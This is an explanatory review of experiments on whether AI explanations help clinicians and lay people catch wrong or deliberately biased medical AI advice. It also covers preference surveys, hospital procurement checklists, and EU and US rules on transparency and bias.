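An auditor can run a counterfactual test on a language model without doctors, but finding out whether an explanation changes how doctors respond to a bad recommendation requires an experiment with them. A good experiment gives two groups of doctors the same cases and the same AI output, shows only one group an explanation, and includes cases where the AI is wrong. If explanations help doctors catch mistakes, the group that sees them should do better on those cases. If explanations only make the AI more convincing, that group will do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, a pattern called over-reliance.

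### A model with a built-in bias

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. On two cases without AI, they got 73.0% of these judgements right.

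Six more cases came with AI scores from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis, and about half of the clinicians also saw Grad-CAM heat maps. The scores came from an ordinary model in three cases and from a model with a deliberate bias in the other three. According to the study's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, each clinician saw one of three biases. The model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, or of COPD when the X-ray had been through a particular image filter. The other two diagnoses had ordinary scores. None of the biases involved race.

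| Change in accuracy from baseline, in points (95% interval) | Scores only | Scores and heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Accuracy on the biased diagnosis probably fell by much more than 11.3 points, because that figure averages over three diagnoses and the researchers had biased only one. If the whole drop came from that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

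With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The interval includes a benefit of 7 points, which would have undone more than half of the damage, but it also includes a slight worsening. Clinicians with heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

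Some of these heat maps should have been easy to question. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the "pneumonia" model with the age bias was actually trained to predict age. For one patient who didn't have pneumonia, its heat map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, yet some clinicians still diagnosed it. Sarah Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who has seen only a few heat maps may not know that a highlighted collarbone is a reason to doubt the model.

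A racial shortcut would probably be harder to spot than this one, because racial information is spread across most of a chest X-ray and the heat map might highlight the lungs. The image filter is more like a racial shortcut, since it changes the whole picture.

The experiment also tested only one direction of error, because all three biases made the model diagnose disease too often. Heat maps appeared only when a score was above 50, so if a model had underdiagnosed Black patients by giving them low scores, clinicians would have had no heat maps to inspect.

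### Written reasons for wrong advice

A written explanation is easier to understand than a heat map, so it might also be easier to check. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this with 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, though the paper often calls them physicians.

Each student worked through 15 exam cases, choosing the right medicine from five options. For each case, the student spread 100 points over the options, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then spread the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions in the bank, while the students had averaged 61.7% on ten questions of the same type. "Accuracy" in the results is the share of points on the correct medicine, so it measures confidence as well as choice.

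| Student's first choice | AI advice | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Showing the AI's reasons raised students' scores by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, students gained 3.3 points on average, and a hospital that looked only at the average would call the explanations a success. The largest loss was among students who first picked the right medicine and then received wrong advice, though they should have been able to catch the error. They ended with 35.7 points on the right answer if they saw only the advice, and 21.3 if they also saw the reasons.

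Moving towards the AI's answer isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a student puts 30 points on a medicine, and an AI that is right 73% of the time then recommends it. If the AI's mistakes fall evenly on the other four options, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

0.30 × 0.73 / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) = 0.82

The student should go from 30 points to 82. Khanna and colleagues ran this calculation backwards to find how accurate the students assumed the AI was. Without reasons, students acted as if the AI were 84% accurate on cases it got right and 76% accurate on cases it got wrong. With reasons, these figures rose to 88% and 79%. The students already relied on the AI too much, and the reasons made them rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong.

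Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and that people treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. Their mathematical model assumes that the reasons are equally fluent, and the students' behaviour is consistent with that model.

They also expected that showing the AI's uncertainty would protect students. Some students saw two medicines with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, instead of one recommendation. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered the share of points these students put on the right answer by 6.6 percentage points (from 18.2% to 11.6%), compared with 3.1 (from 10.4% to 7.3%) for students who saw a single recommendation. The paper says the harm more than doubled, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two losses could be the same. With or without reasons, students who saw probabilities put more points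 on the right answer when the AI was wrong, but they gained less from correct advice.

People without medical training respond to written reasons in much the same way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly ten. All four groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and three also saw an explanation: a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a paragraph from a language model.

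| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author gives the same figures for written explanations, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose 11 points. It rose only about one point for melanoma, the most dangerous diagnosis to miss.

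The written explanations could have been faithful only by luck. An image classifier made each prediction, and the researchers then had a separate model, GPT-4V, explain the result without access to what had driven it. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match, which is a standard warning sign. Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people did better with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, which suggests that they followed the text without judging its quality.

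### Are doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible skin diseases from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Doctors who saw only predictions gained the most, 25.8 points, and those who also saw written explanations gained the least, 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference between these two groups has an interval from about −21 to +4, so it may be due to chance.

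When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. Orson Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A doctor who starts with 11.5% of diagnoses right can lose at most 11.5 points, and probably less on the images the AI got wrong. The lay people chose between two answers and started near 70%, so they could lose much more. If a doctor replaces a wrong diagnosis of eczema with the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease, the measured accuracy doesn't change, even though the AI has changed the doctor's mind and perhaps the treatment. A better measure would count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong answer.

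The researchers tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. The researchers called people "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignores the AI can meet this definition by being bad at the task. A doctor who never looked at the AI's advice, and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, would still count as deferential about three times in four if the AI was wrong on two or three images. The definition also partly explains why the most deferential people had the lowest accuracy before they saw any AI advice.

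Written explanations did have one advantage. The correlation between doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with them, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, and that benefit might outweigh a loss of a few points of accuracy.

### Who answers first

In each of the two main groups, half of the participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's diagnosis and again afterwards. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis when they first diagnosed each image, then diagnosed it again with the AI's output hidden.

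Final accuracy was about the same whether doctors saw the AI's diagnosis before or after making their own. But Xu and colleagues report worse results when people saw wrong AI advice first, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Among doctors who saw written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when its diagnosis came first. With 153 doctors divided over eight conditions, each condition had about 19, so the difference is only three or four doctors.

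Asking clinicians to answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance, though it takes little effort and seems sensible. Every student in Khanna and colleagues' experiment recorded an answer before seeing the advice, and many still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. On a ward, clinicians may not be able to answer first. A deterioration alarm brings the nurse to the bedside, so the nurse usually learns the AI's assessment before forming an opinion.

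### When the AI is less accurate for one group

Xu and colleagues balanced their images between light and dark skin and trained their models to perform similarly on both. With ordinary training, the melanoma model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each condition) differed by 9.1 points between light and dark skin. Training with the fairness constraint reduced the gap to 2.1 points.

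With AI assistance, the gap in lay people's own accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 points to 1.7, and the gap for doctors fell from 4.6 to 2.9. These results combine everyone who received AI assistance, including people who saw no explanation, so they aren't evidence that explanations reduce disparities. People probably moved towards the answers of a model that was nearly as good on dark skin as on light, but that isn't certain because no group used an unbalanced model for comparison. The doctors' original gap of 4.6 points is also well within the interval for their remaining gap, which runs from −1.8 to 7.6 points.

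The choice of images may also have helped. The researchers selected images for the doctors so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. On the full test set, its balanced accuracy for the four main skin diseases was only 48%. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the skin-tone gap in doctors' diagnoses and one with 47% accuracy widened it. The 47% and 48% figures don't measure quite the same thing, but their similarity is a reason to think the gap might not shrink if doctors used this model on ordinary patients.

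A short calculation shows how explanations could make such a gap worse. Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, g the gain in people's accuracy on those cases, and l the loss on the others. The average effect of the AI is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

Suppose the AI is right for 90% of patients in group A and 60% in group B, and people react as the lay participants did.

| Average change in accuracy | Group A | Group B | Difference |
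| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +6.3 | −0.7 | 7.0 |
| With written explanation | +10.0 | −0.4 | 10.4 |

Neither group does worse with the explanation than with the prediction alone, but the difference between the groups grows by almost half. This is because the difference equals the gap in the AI's accuracy multiplied by g + l, and a persuasive explanation increases both g and l. This can happen even if the explanation never mentions race or skin tone. The calculation assumes that people respond to the AI the same way for both groups and at any level of accuracy, which no experiment has confirmed.

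Below some level of accuracy, explanations do harm on average too. On these figures, written explanations beat the prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. For the students in Wuhan, the break-even point is about 44%. A model's accuracy can be well above these levels for a hospital's patients as a whole but below them for a small group.

### Studies in which explanations helped

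Other experiments have found benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with help from an AI. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only its predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a statistically significant difference. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. An earlier study of similar software, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite it as another study in which the type of assistance made no significant difference to accuracy; greater trust without greater accuracy is a poor result if the AI is sometimes wrong.

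A study's design can also make over-reliance look like a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge. In such cases, an explanation that made people follow the AI blindly would produce perfect scores.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched for all studies of medical imaging in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. They found 51, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. They read another 90 papers in full but excluded them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. They concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a study of six radiologists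 can hardly show how radiologists in general respond.

One study in the review asked 35 neurosurgeons to interpret MRI scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The predictions therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points of improvement. A hospital that compared only doctors without AI and doctors with explained AI would see the full six-point improvement and might credit all of it to the explanations.

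Ud Din and colleagues suggest that explanations based on examples or medical concepts may help more than heat maps, which improve clinicians' opinions of the AI more reliably than their decisions. Xu and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about examples, because similar images helped lay people more than heat maps did when the AI was right, but also misled them more when it was wrong. The software had picked images with the same label as the AI's prediction, so a wrong prediction came with several images that seemed to confirm it. Showing the most similar images regardless of their label might work better, because some could contradict the prediction.

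### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments disappears after subtracting the effect of the prediction itself. The table shows what each explanation added, in percentage points. For the study by Jabbour and colleagues, it treats the ordinary model's advice as right and the biased model's advice as wrong, which is only roughly accurate.

| | People | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
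| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Heat map | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Written | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Written | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Heat maps made little difference, while written explanations swayed people strongly towards the AI's answer. This may be because people mostly don't know what to do with a heat map but find a paragraph easy to believe. Because of this difference, hospitals can't take the heat map results as reassurance about software that gives written explanations. The language models in these experiments, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may also give more convincing explanations for the mistakes they still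 make.

Expertise probably matters, though the evidence doesn't isolate its effect. Knowing the right answer didn't fully protect the students in Wuhan, since those who had first chosen the right medicine were hurt the most by a good argument for a wrong one. Experienced doctors might hold on to a correct diagnosis more firmly. Testing this requires a task they usually get right without help, and the skin photographs were far too hard.

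Some kinds of error are also easier to catch than others. GPT-4o's mistakes were scattered over different medicines, and a student who knew the pharmacology could have caught each one separately. A systematic bias is harder to notice one patient at a time. Many people over 80 with respiratory failure do have pneumonia, so a high score for one of them does not look wrong. Each clinician in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw only three cases with biased scores, too few to work out that the model gave every patient over 80 a high score. Someone with a few hundred scores could sort them by age and see the pattern in minutes, without heat maps.

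### The decision that nobody tested

In all of these experiments, people diagnosed or treated individual patients. Explanations might work better for a committee deciding whether to deploy a model, but none of these studies tested that. None tested whether an explanation would reveal a racial bias planted in a model, either.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* comes closer to addressing race. Fifty American physicians each watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, chosen at random. They proposed a plan, then used an AI system and could revise the plan. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was partly about demographics, because knowing this would have made them more guarded. This design can show whether AI assistance changes how doctors treat the two patients, but it can't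 separate the effect of race from that of sex, because the patients differed in both. It also can't show what explanations contribute, because only the patient was randomized.

An experiment on deployment decisions would be feasible. Researchers could give reviewers the documents for several models, some of which miss more disease in Black patients. One group would see each model's accuracy and explanations, another would see its accuracy and a table of error rates by race, and a third would see all three. Some of the models would have to be fair, to distinguish reviewers who can spot bias from those who reject everything. If 50% of reviewers in one group rejected a biased model and 70% did in another, about 90 people per group would give researchers a good chance of detecting the difference. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than that for each half of their experiment.

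## What clinicians, hospitals and regulators ask of explanations

No one has yet run an experiment on deployment decisions, so developers who want to know which explanations are worth building mostly ask clinicians which ones they like. These surveys and interviews are small, and most measure opinions because opinions are easier to collect than decisions.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

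Brown and colleagues, whose ward model supplied the earlier examples of explanations, showed attributions, counterfactuals and rules to 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. Each participant reviewed five patients the model had flagged as high risk. After each explanation, they rated statements about it from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also listed the five measurements they thought best showed the patient was at risk, and could change the list after each explanation.

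| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the list of five measurements | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attribution ranked first every time, by a small margin. After adjustment for the order of the explanations and differences between participants, its lead in trust was about a fifth of a point on the scale. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust were small enough to be due to chance.

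Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important inputs in an attribution. That makes sense on a busy ward, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that SHAP in this format could be less accurate for some groups than for others.

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first, and suggest that explanations can improve decisions by drawing attention to important features. Their study can't show an improvement, because participants made no decisions about care. The researchers created synthetic patients by altering some values in real high-risk records to raise the risk further, and had an expert confirm that the results looked realistic and high-risk. Participants therefore never saw a plainly mistaken alarm. All three explanations increased their trust, but the study could not show whether they would have trusted a bad prediction just as readily.

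*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) included bad predictions. The study recruited ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine. Each clinician reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and a model's prediction of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. They saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that imitated the model for similar patients, and a Bayesian network, a separate, inherently interpretable model. SHAP was the most popular, with 72% of the infectious disease specialists' choices and 44% of the emergency doctors'. A researcher timed two clinicians as they thought aloud, and they spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree.

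The researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. The clinicians still agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), even if they accepted every correct one. The SHAP explanations matched the model's output for all 50 patients used, so their faithfulness to the model did not signal when it was wrong.

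This looks like serious over-reliance, but the study can't show how much of it the explanations caused, because no clinicians judged the cases without explanations and everyone saw all three kinds before saying whether they agreed. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done with that patient during the pandemic. Some of those patients were probably borderline, so a clinician who agreed with the model may have made a reasonable decision.

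Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. A sample of ten people is too small to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that senior doctors are harder to mislead. Two clinicians rated each case, and they often rated the same explanation differently, so a hospital that installs the most popular format will still give some staff explanations they find unhelpful.

### When two explanations disagree

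*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units reacted when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert. The interviewers showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's vital signs will trigger the hospital's early warning system. The prototype displayed each alert beside the three factors that mattered most according to each method.

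For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the second method left it out. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians mostly didn't mind, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient after an alert regardless of what was on the list. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

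This attitude is sensible for someone who is about to examine the patient anyway. But the researchers picked only alerts that were correct, and a nurse on a real ward doesn't know which alerts those are. If the nurse can safely ignore a bad explanation only when the prediction is right, the explanation doesn't help the nurse tell whether the prediction is right.

Disagreement between the methods matters more to an auditor. An auditor who saw only the second method's list for the first patient could conclude that the model gave little weight to the vital sign that triggered the alarm. If that sign were oxygen saturation, the auditor might decide that the model didn't depend on the pulse oximeter and skip the test that would reveal unequal errors.

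Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and clinicians have no experience of its accuracy, and that they matter less later, especially to experts. A hospital could give clinicians some of that experience sooner by showing them the results of its own silent phase, including how often the alarm was wrong. Six participants also wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased, which a list of factors doesn't show.

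One junior doctor worried that outputs from these tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data over a colleague's intuition. An explanation could make this worse. A surgeon who wants to keep a patient on the ward could cite three reassuring factors from it, while the intensive care doctor who disagrees may have only a feeling that something is wrong.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, re-examined 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors.

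A doctor who assumes the hospital has already checked the model can reasonably want instructions rather than an audit report. But the hospital would be wrong to infer from this that nobody needs the audit report.

### Why popularity is a poor test

A good explanation should lower a clinician's trust when the model is wrong, which for a ward alarm could be most of the time.

Suppose an alarm goes off 100 times and is right ten times. Without explanations, nurses act on eight of the correct alarms and 45 of the false ones. Explanation A makes every alarm more convincing, so they act on nine correct alarms and 60 false ones. Explanation B makes the false alarms look doubtful, so they act on nine correct alarms and only 20 false ones. B is better because nurses catch as many patients as with A and make 40 fewer wasted visits. But if a researcher asks nurses after every alarm whether the explanation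 increased their trust, they will say yes every time with A and mostly no with B.

Real surveys don't usually cover a hundred alarms in a row, and clinicians might grow to like B after a few weeks. The example shows only that the two rankings can be opposite. Something similar happened with the medical students in Wuhan, who found GPT-4o's reasons persuasive whether or not its advice was right.

Preference surveys are still a good way to find confusing layouts and unwanted detail, which matter because nurses can't benefit from explanations they can't read. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that future studies collect clinicians' decisions before and after each explanation. That would make the same ten cases far more informative with little extra work.

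Research on fairness between groups of patients is even scarcer. Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 studies from 2018 to 2025. The review is labelled a meta-analysis in its subtitle, but the studies were too different for the reviewers to combine their effects. Only three of the studies explicitly evaluated whether explanations were fair across demographic groups, and seven discussed racial or gender bias in explanations.

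By contrast, 87% of the 62 studies reported that their methods had made the model more interpretable. Only 16 measured how closely the explanations followed the model, and 18 reported involving clinicians in development or evaluation. The reviewers had already excluded studies that scored below five on a ten-point quality checklist, so the weakest papers don't account for these gaps.

Even with a favourable result on explanation fairness, a hospital wouldn't know whether the model itself is fair, so it would still have to ask for the model's error rates.

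### What a hospital asks before it buys

According to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, American hospitals have no standard procedure for checking an AI product for bias, and many lack the staff and processes to evaluate AI at all. Several organisations have published guides in response.

A checklist from the American Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2025), not the British group with the same initials, turns principles into yes-or-no questions in five areas: usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. Developers and hospitals can use it to review themselves or to prepare for an independent review. Fairness and transparency are separate areas, so a good SHAP chart can't stand in for answers to the fairness questions. Reviewers still have to ask for the evidence behind each fairness answer, because a yes reveals little about how anyone assessed fairness.

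The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) focuses more on the vendor. It covers a product from the first justification for buying it to incident response and retirement, and includes sample contract language and about 15 pages of questions for vendors. The council's cybersecurity group produced the guide, so it treats AI as another third-party risk. This approach is useful for clinical models because the vendor can change the software after the hospital has approved it.

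Runquist's viewpoint article, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026), is written for the executives who decide what to buy. The four imperatives are to set up governance before deployment, demand transparency from vendors, build equity into clinical work and make disparities visible. Runquist provides an equity checklist to use before procurement, model contract clauses, and criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a variable, and proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Runquist doesn't claim to offer a new framework, and acknowledges that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

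A checklist's usefulness depends on its questions. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have done well on "Is race an input?" and "Are the most important inputs clinically sensible?" A checklist should also include "What exactly does the model predict?" and "How ill are Black and White patients with the same score?"

Contract clauses matter because the hospital usually depends on the vendor for data. To count missed deteriorations by race, it needs the scores of all patients, including those who never set off the alarm, along with the threshold and software version in use at the time. If the product stores only the alarms, nobody can do the count afterwards. A hospital has more power to insist that the product store these records before it signs the contract than after it has trained 500 nurses to use the product.

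Setting criteria for keeping race in a model is more cautious than banning it outright. KFF describes a broad movement away from race-based tools, and the kidney equation shows why. But a ban would also cover a model that uses race to correct for misleading oximeter readings. A committee could ask the developer to fit the model with and without race, then compare missed cases and false alarms in each group. It should also ask whether the hospital could measure what race stands in for, such as true arterial oxygen.

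Published accounts of a hospital committee accepting or rejecting a product because of an explanation seem to be very rare. The closest well-known case is the pneumonia project, but there a research team made the decision, after reading the rules of a different model. CHAI has published its checklist filled in for a Mayo Clinic model that predicts asthma attacks in children, but as an example of how to complete the form. Hospitals have little incentive to publish their rejections, so the real number could be much higher. Nobody yet knows how often explanations change what hospitals buy, or whether those changes are for the better.

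### The European rules

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, and a clinical model can be high-risk in two ways. Annex I lists product laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation, so a model can be high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients, so a model can also be high-risk because of how it is used.

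Most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems covered through Annex I, including medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act's main provision on transparency, Article 13, mostly requires documentation. The company that provides the system must give the hospital instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and planned changes. The system must also be transparent enough for the hospital to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

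Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information for explaining its output, but only "where applicable". It doesn't mention SHAP, heat maps or written reasons. This is a weaker requirement than people often assume. Bergomi and colleagues, for instance, write that the Act will require any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. A company could plausibly argue that a nurse can interpret a ward score of 62 from a table showing how many patients with that score went on to deteriorate. For many nurses, that table would be more useful than an attribution.

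Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for the specific people or groups on whom the company intends it to be used. The article doesn't mention race, specify a fairness criterion or set a maximum gap in performance between groups. A company might report results by age and sex but decide that reporting them by ethnicity wasn't appropriate, and a hospital that wanted those results would have to dispute the decision.

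Measuring the gap requires data on ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, because bias can also come from how they use them. But a hospital that has never recorded ethnicity will still have no ethnicity data to analyse.

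The same regulation lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection, and medical device law is among the product laws listed. The duties that begin to apply to medical devices in August 2028 could therefore be narrower than the current text of Article 13 suggests, although the regulation requires the level of protection to stay the same.

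Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a separate right to ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Of the European provisions, this comes closest to a right to have a single case explained, but it covers the hospital's decision and doesn't require a calculation of what each input contributed.

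It also applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked as non-urgent might be able to use it, but a patient whose X-ray was wrongly cleared by a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device could not. An explanation of one case is also poor evidence of discrimination. If a hospital tells a patient that their pulse, breathing and age made them a low priority, the patient still can't tell whether the system wrongly gives people of their ethnicity low priority twice as often as other people.

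The Act also uses "transparency" for Article 50's requirement that companies make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act* reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt some diagnostic tools that only trained health professionals use, since those professionals obviously know they are using AI. A vendor that advertises compliance with the Act's transparency rules may be referring only to this disclosure requirement.

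### The American rules

In April 2024 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule that, according to *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, makes healthcare organisations liable for discrimination resulting from their use of AI. This applies even if a hospital bought the model from someone else.

The final rule bans discrimination through tools that support care decisions. It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It doesn't require an explanation of each output or a table of error rates by group.

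Checking the inputs for race would have found the old kidney equation immediately, but not the algorithm that predicted cost. The general ban could still apply to the cost algorithm, because the ban concerns discrimination and not just inputs. But a hospital that only searched for race variables would have had no reason to examine that algorithm until somebody complained. To know whether it is complying with the ban, a hospital has to measure subgroup performance, whether or not the rule requires it.

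American law addresses explanations of individual outputs mainly in its test for what counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption. The law doesn't create a general duty to explain, because a company can instead put its product through FDA review, as the makers of eCARTv5 did.

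The condition concerns whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they catch its mistakes when they do. A nurse can't tell from a list of vital signs with a number beside each whether a neural network combined them sensibly, though the list might look like a basis for review. Meeting the condition doesn't show whether a tool treats groups fairly, because a clinician reviewing one recommendation sees only one patient.

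Federal health-IT rules take a third approach and require documentation. A rule finalised in December 2023 required developers of certified health record systems to give users specified information about the predictive tools they supply, including the data behind each tool and how the developer validated the tool and assessed its fairness. A committee would find this more useful than a sample explanation, although a developer's fairness results from other hospitals may not hold locally.

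Runquist says federal requirements are being narrowed, and discusses how well the four imperatives hold up as that happens. A hospital should therefore check the current text of these rules before relying on them. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024), a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, recommends that hospitals, developers and regulators share responsibility for bias. That will be difficult if the hospital is liable for discrimination while the vendor holds the information needed to detect it. If federal rules require less disclosure from vendors, hospitals will have to get more of it through their contracts, and small hospitals have the least bargaining power.
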